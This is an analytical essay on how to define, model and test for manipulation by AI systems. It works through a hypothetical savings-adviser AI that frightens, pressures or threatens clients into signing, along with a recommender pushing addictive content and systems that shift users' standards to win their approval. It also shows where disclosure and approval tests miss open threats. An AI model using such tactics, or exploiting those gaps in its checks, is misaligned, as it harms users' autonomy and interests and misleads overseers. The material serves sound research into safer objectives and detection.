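The savings adviser could use a graded version. Let $E$ be the client's alarm on a scale from 0 to 10, $D$ the danger she is really in, and $w(D)$ the alarm that this danger warrants. Instead of holding $E$ at a baseline, the objective counts it only up to the warranted level:

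$$\tilde E=\min\big(E,\,w(D)\big).$$

Suppose the chance that a client joins is $0.1+0.05E$, where $E$ is her level of alarm, and that a pension of £90 a week warrants an alarm of 6. An accurate description of living on that income raises her alarm to 6 and scores 0.4. A horror story raises it to 9 and her real chance of joining to 0.55, but it also scores 0.4, because the objective counts alarm only up to the warranted level. For a client whose generous pension warrants no alarm, both score 0.1, the same as silence. The adviser therefore gets credit for honest bad news but none for exaggerating it. A label on fear alone could not do this. For a firm selling a risky fund, the objective would instead have to treat each client as at least as worried as the facts warrant, because false reassurance would win more sales than false alarm.

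The designer must also hold $D$ at its baseline, to stop the adviser from changing the facts so that they justify the fear. An arsonist who shouts "Fire!" gives a true warning about a fire he started. Similarly, an adviser could talk a client out of her old pension and then alarm her by truthfully saying she has none.

The graph can include the fit, but the standard of fit, $w$, has to come from outside the graph. This causes little difficulty for a burning theatre, since almost everyone agrees that people should be frightened enough to leave. It is much harder to say how alarmed someone should be by a one-in-ten chance of poverty at seventy. Noggle admits that there are no established criteria for deciding which emotion a situation calls for, and that reasonable people disagree about whether to be angry or just annoyed.

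In Janice's case, the arrow into "whether the guilt fits" comes from a node for whether she did something wrong. A modeller can draw this node as easily as the one for the fire, but has to make a moral judgement to fill in its value. Jill's case also requires a judgement about relevance. Her anxiety is a fitting response to her employer's plans but has no bearing on the holidays, so the designer has to specify which dangers bear on which decisions.

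Accounts also differ on what the fear should fit. Suppose an usher smells burnt toast, sincerely believes there is a fire and shouts a warning. The audience's fear fits their evidence, but there is no fire. Jason Hanna would judge the fear by an objective standard. On Noggle's 1996 account, the standard is the norms as the influencer sees them, so the sincere usher isn't a manipulator. Ordinary usage doesn't settle which standard is right, because people seem to use "manipulation" in both ways.

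Barnhill adds a condition that is even harder to draw in a graph. In her view, making someone act too selfishly isn't necessarily manipulation, even though the person falls short of an ideal. She therefore requires the lapse to be of a kind that *typically* goes against the person's interests, or is likely to in the present context. The word "typically" allows the condition to cover a nurse who flirts with a stubborn heart patient to get him to take his medicine, which Barnhill calls manipulation although it is good for him. But it also makes the label depend on how such lapses affect other people on other occasions, which a graph of this patient doesn't show.

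### Good reasons used as levers

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that a manipulator can leave the other person's reasoning intact. His first example is a presidential candidate, Jones, who needs the votes of religious conservatives and quotes Scripture at his rallies, although he doubts that God exists. The voters infer that Jones is like them, and his plan depends on their ability to do so.

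One could reply that Jones still damages their reasoning by giving them a false belief. Gorin tries to remove that fault in later examples. In one, Candidate Green cares only about global warming but can't win on it, so she adopts whatever other policies are most popular, argues for them persuasively and wins. Gorin stipulates that those policies are also the right ones, so people who vote for her because of them have good reasons. He still thinks she has manipulated them, because she would have used bad reasons if those had worked better.

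The example isn't decisive, because a defender of the trickery account can say that Green misled her voters, most of whom oppose her climate policy, about what she would do in office. Another of Gorin's examples is harder to answer this way. A man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. To earn her trust, he first gives her sensible advice and sound arguments, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Everything she has come to believe about the matters they discussed may be true.

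Gorin later proposed that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it bypasses or damages anyone's reasoning. A designer can represent this with arrows into the message:

what the client has reason to do → what the adviser says ← what will get her signature

To test the adviser, the designer changes whether the plan suits the client and keeps everything that might persuade the client the same. An adviser that tracks reasons stops recommending the plan, while one that aims only for a signature keeps recommending it. Testing whether the message changes with the facts and the client can't separate these two advisers, because both tailor true statements to the listener. The designer has to make the change by intervention, since as long as the popular policies are also the right ones, Green's record looks the same as that of a candidate who chose them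 because they were right.

The test would probably not count the advice of the man who was planning a lie as manipulation. Only good advice would have earned his friend's trust, so if her reasons had changed, his advice would have changed with them. If he manipulated her, it was because of his purpose, which can't be determined from how well his advice tracked her reasons.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo (2025) argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons by exploiting her ability to reason and act. The manipulator's plan succeeds only if her deliberation works. If he is right, a designer who approves the causal path through deliberation has approved the path that manipulators use.

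Renzo's account also covers people who do the right thing for the wrong reason. Suppose a plan suits a client, but she joins because the adviser has invented a deadline. An adviser rewarded for clients' correct decisions would still get full credit. The designer could withhold that credit only by adding a variable for the client's reason for acting, and clients may not know their own reasons.

Both accounts need a list of the client's reasons. The list could contain what would in fact be good for her, what seems good to her given her beliefs, or what she morally ought to do. Suppose joining a plan would make her richer but break a promise to support her sister. An adviser that urges her to join tracks her financial reasons and ignores her moral ones. The arrow looks the same whichever reasons the first node stands for, so somebody has to specify them.

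### Raising the cost of refusal

Nagging and peer pressure can influence people without tricking them. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that refusing a drug will upset him. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is best, but takes it to stay on good terms. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult, so Faden, Beauchamp and King place the case between persuasion and coercion and call it manipulation. Joel Feinberg similarly ranked ways of getting people to act by how much force they involve, from compulsion to simple requests, with manipulation between coercion and persuasion. Marcia Baron and Allen Wood have also described manipulation by pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of these writers hold only that some manipulation consists of pressure.

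Pressure works by changing what the options cost. Emotional blackmail is the clearest example. Suppose a client who lives alone enjoys the savings adviser's weekly call and would pay £50 a year to keep it. She calculates, correctly, that the plan would leave her £30 a year worse off. The adviser tells her that the calls will stop unless she joins, and means it. She joins:

the adviser's threat → the cost of refusing → belief → deliberation → choice

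Her beliefs are accurate, and she reasons soundly that losing £30 is better than losing something worth £50 to her. An objective that counts the path through belief and deliberation as legitimate therefore gives the adviser full credit.

The designer could label the client's loss from refusing as delicate and hold it at what it would have been without the threat. There would then be no reward for making the threat. But a firm that waives the first year's fee for anyone who joins this week also increases the client's loss from refusing, because she would miss the waiver. Few people would call that manipulation. One difference is that the waiver offers the client something extra, while the threat takes away something she would otherwise have kept. Even this difference depends on what she was entitled to expect. If the firm had always reserved its calls for members and had been phoning her as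 a favour, the threat would look more like the end of a free trial.

Pressure also comes in degrees, and the graph doesn't show where it becomes manipulation or coercion. Joel Rudinow narrows the account by counting pressure as manipulative only if the manipulator aims it at a weakness they suppose will leave the target unable to resist. The lonely client's need for company might qualify, but a dislike of paying full price probably wouldn't. The designer would then need a variable for the weakness and a way to distinguish a weakness from an ordinary preference.

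### Changing the situation

Rudinow's malingerer, the man on the water tower, tricks the police in order to corner the clinic. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the hospital's rules oblige a psychiatrist who isn't fooled to admit him:

the scene → what the police officer believes → the request → the psychiatrist's options → admission

If the designer protects only the psychiatrist's beliefs and feelings, the malingerer gets full credit for his admission. Protecting the police officer's beliefs as well would catch this version. But suppose the rules required the hospital to admit anyone the police had brought down from a tower, and the man truthfully told everyone that he was well. The psychiatrist would have just as little choice about admitting him, even though nobody had a false belief.

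Noggle originally declined to call this manipulation and suggested "maneuvering" instead. He compared it to herding cattle rather than riding a horse. Barnhill distinguishes manipulating a person from manipulating a situation by the response each produces. Someone manipulates a person if he gets a faulty response from her, even by altering her surroundings, as the baking homeowner does. He manipulates a situation if he changes it so that the response he wants becomes the right one. In her example of the latter, a couple are arguing about a camping trip when one of them asks the children who wants to go. The children cheer, and the other parent agrees rather than disappoint them.

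Emotional blackmail is hard to place on either side. It removes an option, since the client can no longer refuse and keep her weekly call, but it seems at least as personal an attack as planting a handkerchief to mislead Othello. A causal graph can distinguish the two cases, because the handkerchief changes what Othello believes about his situation, while the blackmail changes the client's situation and leaves her with a true belief about it. We can't tell from the graph whether that difference matters morally.

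People can manipulate a situation without changing anyone's decision. Noggle points out that politicians who redraw electoral districts in their own favour can win without persuading any voters. A savings firm could similarly gain members by changing its rules so that clients who don't answer a letter join automatically. A client who never opens the letter becomes a member without any change to her beliefs, feelings or reasoning, so declaring any of these delicate doesn't affect the firm's score.

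### Giving in as a mistake

Several philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This covers more of the familiar cases than either does alone, but doesn't explain why two such different things belong together. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle offers an explanation called the Mistake Account, on which all ordinary manipulation works by inducing mistakes. Trickery leads its victim to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state, while pressure leads its victim into akrasia, which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. For example, a father may know that he shouldn't buy his son an ice cream before dinner, but buy it anyway because he can't stand the nagging.

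Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether people can act against their own better judgment. Socrates, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, held that nobody who believes a better course is open to him will continue with a worse one. If he was right, the father must have changed his mind about the ice cream by the time he paid for it, and Noggle's account of pressure is wrong.

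To represent akrasia in the graph, the designer adds a node for what the client judges best and compares it with her choice. The graph can contain this standard because it is inside the person, unlike the standard for whether fear is fitting. The designer still has to measure the judgement separately from the choice, when the client may be telling herself that she wanted to join all along.

The harder problem for the Mistake Account is that giving in to pressure can be sensible. The lonely client who values her weekly call at £50 judges it best, given the adviser's threat, to join a plan that costs her £30. She follows that judgement, so she isn't akratic. She would be akratic if she valued the call at only £20 and joined because she couldn't bring herself to say no. The threat and the path are the same in both cases, but on the Mistake Account, only the second is manipulation.

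A defender can reply that pressure strong enough to make giving in rational is coercion. In 1992, Michael Kligman and Charles Culver defined coercion in roughly this way, as using incentives so strong that no one could reasonably expect a rational person to resist. But a threat to stop a weekly phone call is hardly that strong. The patient who takes a drug to keep his doctor's goodwill may also be choosing reasonably, and Faden, Beauchamp and King used his case as an example of manipulation because he could have refused. Either some manipulative pressure doesn't depend on akrasia, or cases like these aren't manipulation.

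The philosopher Shlomo Cohen has questioned the step from pressure to akrasia. He also doubts that mistakes are bad in a way that explains why manipulation is bad. Being manipulated can feel like a violation, but making a mistake usually doesn't. In *Manipulation*, an editorial for the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, De Marco and Davies announced an exchange between Noggle and Cohen for September 2026, with replies from four other authors to follow in March 2027.

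For the designer, each account adds something to the graph and leaves a different judgement to be made elsewhere.

| Account | What the graph must contain | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Trickery | Beliefs, desires, emotions and attention, the facts they should fit, and how well they fit | The standard of fit, including what is relevant |
| Reason-tracking | What the person has reason to do, with an arrow into the message | Which reasons count |
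| Exploited agency | The person's deliberation and the reason she acts on | Which reason she should have acted on |
| Pressure | What each option costs, and who changed the cost | Which costs people may impose, and how much pressure is too much |
| Mistake | Everything trickery needs, plus her own judgement of what is best | The standard for a faulty state, and whether giving in is a mistake |

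## Accounts that turn on the influencer's intention or care

The usher who mistakes burnt toast for a fire isn't a manipulator on Noggle's 1996 account, because he sincerely thinks the audience should be afraid. So even an account that defines manipulation in terms of faulty beliefs and emotions can depend on the influencer's state of mind. Other philosophers focus mainly on the influencer, but disagree about whether a manipulator must intend to lead someone astray or may just not care whether that happens.

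### Intent, recklessness and habit

An account that requires an intention to lead someone astray covers Iago but leaves out people who simply want their own way. Marcia Baron thinks that aiming to get another person to do what one wants, and being reckless about how, is enough for manipulation. On this view, a salesman who says whatever comes to mind to get a signature can be manipulative without planning to mislead anyone. Baron adds that the manipulator need not be aware of his aim.

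The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks neglect her. The gifts look like an attempt to make them feel guilty, but Joan does not consciously intend that. Manne suggests that people can even behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

Someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan is manipulative. But they would also seem to have to deny that young children are manipulative, and children can be manipulative before they can form complicated intentions. A better reply is that Joan intends to cause the guilt without knowing it. In that case, we need some way to find out what people intend other than asking them, and the same method might work for an AI system.

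Baron has also described manipulativeness as the vice of trying to influence people too much or in the wrong ways. Someone who says nothing when a drunk friend is about to drive home shows the opposite vice, and a savings adviser that kept quiet while a client made an expensive mistake might too. But trying to influence someone too much isn't always manipulative, since a person who keeps offering sound arguments after being asked to stop is a nuisance but not a manipulator.

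### Choosing a method because it works

Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that philosophers have focused too much on what manipulators intend and too little on what they fail to do. He defines manipulation as negligent influence, in which the manipulator chooses a method because it is effective, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. The main test is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one hadn't revealed reasons.

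Like Gorin, Klenk thinks a politician can manipulate voters with good arguments if she chooses those arguments only because they win votes. He takes the same view of a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to pick it up. The manager wants to help and has no wish to make anyone reason badly, but he chose the arrangement because it works.

An influencer can reveal reasons without giving an argument, for example through a picture or a display of emotion, provided this makes the person more likely to recognise her reasons and act on them. A truthful description of winter on £90 a week could therefore pass Klenk's test, although it works partly through fear.

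Gorin judges influence by whether it tracks what the person has reason to do. Klenk thinks that is too demanding, since someone who puts up a poster listing a medicine's real benefits needn't care about the goals of everyone who walks past. He instead judges influence by the choice of method. To apply his test to the savings adviser, a designer could change a chart of the plan's costs so that it no longer helped people understand them but was just as good at getting signatures, then see whether the adviser still used it. Klenk thinks this makes his account suited to causal modelling, but he leaves the modelling to others.

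He adds a second condition, that the chosen method would in fact reveal reasons to the person. Taken literally, this makes an honest adviser a manipulator whenever her explanation confuses a client. The first condition fits better with the idea that manipulation depends on why the influencer chose the method.

### What it is for an agent to intend an effect

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention causally. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this idea, which also underlies Ward's earlier definition of deception. In the refined version, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it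 was guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway, but he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, although he knows the fire will destroy it.

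Slightly simplified, an agent following policy $\pi$ intends the outcomes of a set of variables $Y$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_\pi}\big].$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if the variables in $Y$ still took the values they have under $\pi$. No smaller set may satisfy the condition, which excludes side effects. The full definition also lets the guarantee apply only in some circumstances. A recommender doesn't intend a user to "watch" if she has fallen asleep with the app running, because its choices made no difference.

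In the savings adviser example, the client has a 0.9 chance of joining if the adviser states the facts and alarms her, and a 0.5 chance if the adviser only states the facts. The facts alone would also give 0.9 if something guaranteed that she would be just as alarmed, so the adviser intends to alarm her. If the objective instead holds her alarm at the calm level, the facts alone score as well as the facts with alarm, even without that guarantee, so alarming her is not part of the adviser's reason for acting.

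Ward and colleagues prove that the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive is also the test for whether an agent could intend an outcome. But the incentive is defined for optimal policies, while intention concerns why an agent chose the policy it follows. Cutting every path through the client's fear therefore rules out an intention to frighten her even if the adviser's policy isn't optimal, as long as the adviser's own model and goal match the edited graph. Farquhar and colleagues accordingly describe their agent as one that does not intend to affect the delicate state.

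Intending to influence someone isn't enough to make the influence manipulation. Ward and colleagues imagine a recommender that knows whether a viewer prefers comedy or drama. It can show her what she likes or something addictive, and she watches either way. Both policies earn the full reward, and under both the recommender intends her to watch. Their definition of intention can identify the means an agent uses, but someone still has to judge that addiction is a bad way to get her to watch and that showing her a good comedy isn't.

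### Testing for intention

A behavioural version of the definition doesn't require access to the agent's beliefs. The tester fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they later put a coin directly in front of it, the agent still went to the right, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour.

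This result matters for the savings firm because an agent's intentions depend on the goal it learned, which may differ from the goal its designer scored it on. If the adviser never had a chance to frighten anyone in training, seeking signatures and seeking credit along approved paths would have led to the same behaviour. An adviser that had learned to seek signatures might then frighten clients on purpose as soon as it could.

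The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. A naive reading is that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the explosive until the user named it. Alternatively, naming it may have made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case it may have intended to teach him. The savings firm would face the same problem if it told its adviser that a client was already terrified. The adviser might drop the alarming speech because the fear it wanted was now guaranteed, or because the message had prompted it to be gentle.

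### An adviser with no intention and no care

Suppose the adviser can send either of two letters that contain the same facts. One is plain, and the other opens with a picture so distressing that the client stops reading. If the designer has declared the client's fear delicate, with silence as the default, the objective scores both letters as if she stayed calm and read to the end, so both score 0.5. The second letter actually leaves her frightened and ignorant of the costs, with a 0.4 chance of joining.

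The adviser has no reason to prefer or avoid the distressing letter. If it sends that letter, it doesn't intend to frighten her, so it passes the intention test. But it fails Klenk's test, because it would send the letter whether or not she grasped any reasons.

A defender of the path-specific objective can say that the adviser isn't using the client's fear for anything, so frightening her is a harm, as destroying Alice's car was, but not manipulation. The objective also gives the adviser some concern for reasons, since a letter that left even a calm client uninformed would score only 0.1. Klenk's standard may be too strict to be useful here, because an adviser that explains the fees clearly, but only because clear explanations get signatures, also fails it.

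Passing the intention test depends on a narrow definition of intention. Ward and colleagues distinguish direct intent, which requires that the agent want the outcome, from indirect intent, which also covers the almost certain side effects of what the agent directly intends. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance indirectly intends the deaths. By that standard, an adviser that was almost certain its letter would frighten the client would intend to frighten her.

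The narrow notion of intention also depends on how the agent sees the world. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis doesn't intend that death, because he doesn't know who the pedestrian is. Similarly, an adviser with no representation of fear might learn that certain phrases tend to get signatures. It would not intend to frighten anyone, even if the phrases worked only by frightening people. On Baron's account this could still be reckless, and on Klenk's it would be negligent. I think this is a good reason not to rely on intention alone.

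An adviser that responds to whether its reasons get through also has an incentive to influence the client's fear, wherever fear affects her understanding. Suppose a designer tries to make the adviser care by rewarding it for what the client really understands after reading the letter. The adviser would then choose the plain letter. But if fear stops her reading, it gains by keeping her calm, so there is again a path from its action through her fear to its reward. A designer who wants to avoid that incentive has to look for care somewhere other than in the adviser.

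### Whether an algorithm can manipulate

Suppose an algorithm tries different layouts and notifications and keeps whichever ones increase purchases. It may settle on some that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several ways to describe this. One is that manipulation doesn't require any state of mind, so the algorithm manipulates people. Another is that manipulation requires intent, so the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone. Many people will dislike both answers, and the second would let a firm avoid the charge of manipulation just by automating its sales.

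Some positions fall in between. Jessica Pepp and co-authors suggest that technologies manipulate in a looser sense than people do, and Sven Nyholm calls their influence "manipulation-like". On Klenk's account, a technology's influence can be genuine manipulation, to the extent that the technology operates without concern for how it influences people.

The behavioural definition also makes it possible to require intent while allowing that a machine can have it. When Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It kept hinting if the user suggested an apple, but not if the user said "banana". That is fairly good evidence of an aim, whatever GPT-4's inner life is like. However, the definition suits systems that adapt reliably when their circumstances change, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models do this.

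Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, focuses on the person influenced. The same thing would have been wrong with Othello's beliefs if Iago had been a cyborg, so Klenk proposes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way, whether or not the source has intentions. Even if Desdemona had been unfaithful, Othello could complain about how he came to believe it. This account explains the client's complaint without settling what the adviser is. But it needs a theory of which influences are unjust, and it has trouble with cases such as flirting, where it isn't obvious that anyone has suffered an injustice. Klenk replies that the injustice may be small.

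The last option in the Stanford Encyclopedia is to hold the designer responsible, so that an algorithm is manipulative if its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it from influencing people manipulatively. This fits the path-specific objective well, because the firm can monitor what the adviser's score ignores. For instance, it could count how many clients stop reading, without rewarding the adviser for changing that number.

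Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a way to measure the firm's responsibility, because they define blame separately from intention. For a bad outcome, they compare the action taken with an alternative:

$$\text{blame}=\max(0,\,p-p')\times\frac{N-\max(0,\,c'-c)}{N}.$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities of the outcome under the action and the alternative, and $c$ and $c'$ are their costs. The number $N$, which must exceed the cost of any available action, determines how much cost reduces blame. The overall degree of blame is the highest value across all alternatives.

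Suppose 30 per cent of clients would be too frightened to read the letters if the firm released the adviser untested, and 10 per cent if it tested the letters first. If testing costs 2 units more and $N$ is 10, the firm's blame relative to testing is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$. The blame falls to 0.1 if $N$ is 4. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of $N$ is somewhat subjective.

They also say that an agent generally isn't to blame for an outcome it reasonably thought it couldn't affect. A firm could therefore escape blame for frightening its clients if it couldn't have foreseen that effect. That excuse would be hard to make for an adviser trained on a path-specific objective, since the method depends on the delicate variable being stable. A firm that wants signatures and releases the adviser without checking whether its ordinary letters frighten people comes close to what Baron means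 by recklessness.

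## Tests by disclosure and later endorsement

A firm that checks its adviser before release can use more than the labels it chose in advance. It could tell some clients how the adviser is trying to influence them and see whether the influence still works. It could also ask clients later whether they approve of how the adviser influenced them. Both tests depend on what a person would do or think if she knew more.

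### How much depends on concealment

Alan Strudler's condition was that an influence works only because the person is unaware of it. The disclosure test turns this into a matter of degree. As before, $J$ is 1 if the client joins and $a$ is what the adviser does. Let $W$ be 1 if she fully understands both how the adviser is influencing her and what it wants her to do. The part of the influence that depends on concealment is

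$$C(a)=\Pr(J=1\mid do(a))-\Pr(J=1\mid do(a,W=1)).$$

The first term leaves her awareness at whatever level it would ordinarily have.

The client's chance of joining is 0.1 if the savings adviser keeps quiet and 0.9 if it states the facts and adds an alarming speech. If she then learns that the adviser chose the speech to frighten her into signing, she calms down but still understands the plan, so her chance falls to 0.5. This means that 0.4 of the total effect of 0.8 depended on concealment.

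Out of 100 clients, 90 join in the ordinary case and 50 join when the firm tells them everything, so between 40 and 50 of the 90 would have refused if they had known. These group figures don't show whether a particular client is one of them, which is again a cross-world question.

The disclosure test can give credit for justified fear, which a label on fear can't. A client who faces life on £90 a week may stay alarmed after learning why the adviser described it to her, because the danger is real. A designer could build this into the objective by holding $W$ at 1 when scoring the adviser. The adviser would then get credit for whatever still influences a client who knows its reasons, and the designer wouldn't have to specify how much alarm the danger warrants.

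To do this, the designer needs to know what the adviser is really aiming at, how much the client already understands, and what the client would do if she understood everything. A path label requires none of this. The designer also has to separate exposure from distrust, because a client who hears that the adviser gains from her signature may doubt its facts as well as its speech. If her chance of joining falls to 0.3, $C$ rises to 0.6 even though the facts were true. The designer could estimate the distrust by testing the facts alone, with and without disclosure. If disclosure lowers their effect too, from 0.5 to 0.3, then 0.2 of the loss isn't due to the speech.

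### Experiments on disclosed nudges

Most of the evidence on disclosure concerns nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing options or adding financial incentives. A common nudge is a default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that defaults "typically work best in the dark".

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this by asking people to complete a hypothetical form about their end-of-life care. The form had an answer already ticked for each of five treatments, such as dialysis or a ventilator. The ticked answers favoured prolonging life on some forms and comfort on others. The researchers told some participants about the defaults before they began and the rest only afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing ticked. The table shows the percentage who chose comfort, averaged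 across the five treatments.

| What participants knew | Comfort default | Prolong default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet told about the default | 46.9 | 30.2 | 16.7 |
| Told before choosing | 50.7 | 41.2 | 9.5 |
| Told afterwards, then choosing again | 47.3 | 36.3 | 11.0 |

Going by the first two rows, about 7 of the 17 points depended on concealment. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that telling people about the defaults beforehand weakened their effect but didn't remove it. When participants knew in advance, the difference was significant for dialysis and for the average, but not for the other four treatments. The participants were unusually well educated, and their answers had no real consequences.

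A default can give people a reason to choose an option if they take it as a recommendation. *Nudgeability* describes experiments in which preselecting university courses worked better when people knew that the university administration had done it. But participants in the end-of-life study knew that other people's forms had the opposite answers ticked, so the ticks seem to have given them no reason to choose either answer. The ticks still made a difference of 9.5 points. An influence can therefore survive disclosure without giving the person a reason.

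Later experiments mostly show that defaults still work when people are told about them. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.01 to 0.23. Two corrections for publication bias removed this advantage, while a third raised it to 0.40. It also disappeared when the researchers used only studies that included a group with no nudge. Those studies matter most here, because without such a group we can't tell how large an effect disclosure could have removed. About 88 per cent of the results concerned defaults, and only two came from field experiments.

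Telling people about a nudge doesn't always make them aware of it. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, notes that in several studies only about half the participants or fewer could answer simple questions about what the researchers had disclosed. In two experiments, about a third noticed a preselected option without help, and almost 60 per cent did when a message pointed it out. Even if noticing the option had eliminated its effect, the message would have reduced the overall effect by only about 40 per cent. So an experiment meant to set $W$ to 1 may move it only part of the way.

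The disclosure can itself be a nudge. Michaelsen describes a study in which the disclosure message seemed to change behaviour more than the default did. Some messages told participants that accepting the default would guarantee that the researchers met their objectives, which sounds more like a request than a warning. Disclosure did weaken a default in one experiment on charitable giving, where the share of people who gave away part of a 50-cent bonus fell from 62 to 50 per cent.

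Michaelsen argues that, to counter manipulation, a disclosure should at least tell people that a nudge is present and what it aims to make them do. A label that only identifies a message's author does neither. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policies changed readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Labelling the messages as written by an AI or a human made no significant difference, although 94.6 per cent of the people who saw a label believed it. Smith and colleagues' warnings, which named the tactic and the aim it might serve, greatly reduced an AI adviser's influence. The two experiments differ in other ways, but a firm that discloses only that its adviser is an AI has done little of what the disclosure test requires.

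### Pressure that needs no concealment

The disclosure test fails most clearly with open pressure. Suppose the savings adviser threatens to stop a lonely client's weekly calls unless she joins, and this raises her chance of joining from 0.1 to 0.7. The threat works only if she knows about it, and she also knows what the adviser wants. Full disclosure therefore changes nothing, and $C$ is 0. An adviser scored with $W$ held at 1 would lose its reward for hidden influence but keep its reward for threats, so it would have reason to switch to threats.

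A defender of the test could reasonably say that it is meant to detect concealment, and that designers need another test for pressure. But then an influence can pass the disclosure test and still be illegitimate. Failing the test is stronger evidence than passing it. If an influence loses most of its effect when people understand it, and distrust doesn't explain the loss, the designer has good reason to suspect trickery.

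Michaelsen speculates that how people respond to a disclosed nudge depends largely on whether the behaviour it encourages fits their values and interests. If so, the firm might learn more by asking people directly whether they approve.

### The manipulated judge

An influence passes the endorsement test if the person would approve of how it worked on her once she was well informed and looking back. This test handles cases that the disclosure test gets wrong. The lonely client may resent the threat even though the adviser made it openly, and the guest of honour at a surprise party is usually glad that her friends kept it secret. The person must approve of the influence and not just its result, since a client may be pleased to have a pension and still object to how the adviser frightened her into it.

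The trouble is that the influence may have changed the standards she uses to judge it:

what the adviser does → the client's standards → her later approval

If the firm rewards the adviser for winning her approval, the adviser has an instrumental control incentive over her standards. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective based on a person's final preferences gives the system "carte blanche" to influence them. In their example, a single exposure to conspiracy theories is enough, because Bob becomes a believer who rates the exposure more highly than an unexposed Bob rates being left alone.

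Making Bob well informed may not help, because he could learn exactly how the system converted him and still be grateful, thinking it showed him the truth. If being "well informed" also requires giving up the conspiracy theory, someone has already decided which beliefs are correct.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar problem in real conversations. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant Claude, looking for ones that might give users distorted beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations with user feedback, users approved of those with a moderate or severe risk more often than usual.

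Users' approval stayed above average when they appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs, but fell well below average when the distortion had affected their value judgements or actions. Some users who had sent messages written by the AI regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". One explanation is that a person who acts against her values can still judge the action by those values, whereas a person with a false belief relies on that belief when judging the conversation that led to it. The evidence is only suggestive, because users chose whether to give feedback and a quick rating isn't an informed judgement made later. Still, it counts against using such ratings as the endorsement test.

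### Asking someone the influence hasn't reached

Asking the client before the adviser has had a chance to change her may not fix the test, because her earlier standards may be no better than her later ones. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theory, he will approve in advance of a system that keeps him believing it. Carroll and colleagues point out that such a system would even act to restore his belief if he gave up the theory by himself. Asking him again at intervals wouldn't necessarily help, because he would give the same answer if he still believed it.

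People can also be wrong about what they will come to value. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet. He would approve of an AI assistant that pushed him to become one, but he would then hate the life. His advance approval is a much stronger reason to help him start than to keep encouraging him once he wants to stop.

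The firm could also ask what the client would think now if the adviser had never spoken to her. This can't be observed directly, but a randomised experiment could approximate it. The firm could describe the adviser's methods to clients who hadn't used it and compare their approval with that of clients who had. Suppose 80 per cent of users approve and only 30 per cent of non-users. The adviser may have distorted the users' standards, or the users may have learned something that the others haven't, just as someone who has learned the piano may be grateful for lessons that a beginner would find unbearable. The 50-point difference wouldn't show which had happened.

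Judging by the unexposed client's standards removes the adviser's incentive to change those standards, just as a path-specific objective does when it holds a delicate variable at its baseline. The designer must still decide whose approval counts, when to ask for it and how much the person should know. Labelling a path doesn't require these decisions, although choosing a baseline raises some of the same questions.

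### Judging the change before hearing the argument

Describing an influence to someone can also influence her, particularly if the description includes the argument. Under one proposal, a separate AI model summarizes how the argument is meant to change her beliefs. She reads the summary first, and if she doesn't want her beliefs to change in that way, she never hears the argument.

The proposal assumes that people's beliefs change less when they learn how an argument would change someone's beliefs than when they hear the argument itself. This is plausible in some cases. For example, a woman who notices that a friend has become more extreme after reading certain articles is unlikely to adopt his views as a result. But nobody seems to have tested the assumption for this purpose. Reading a summary first could also roughly double the time people spend on each argument.

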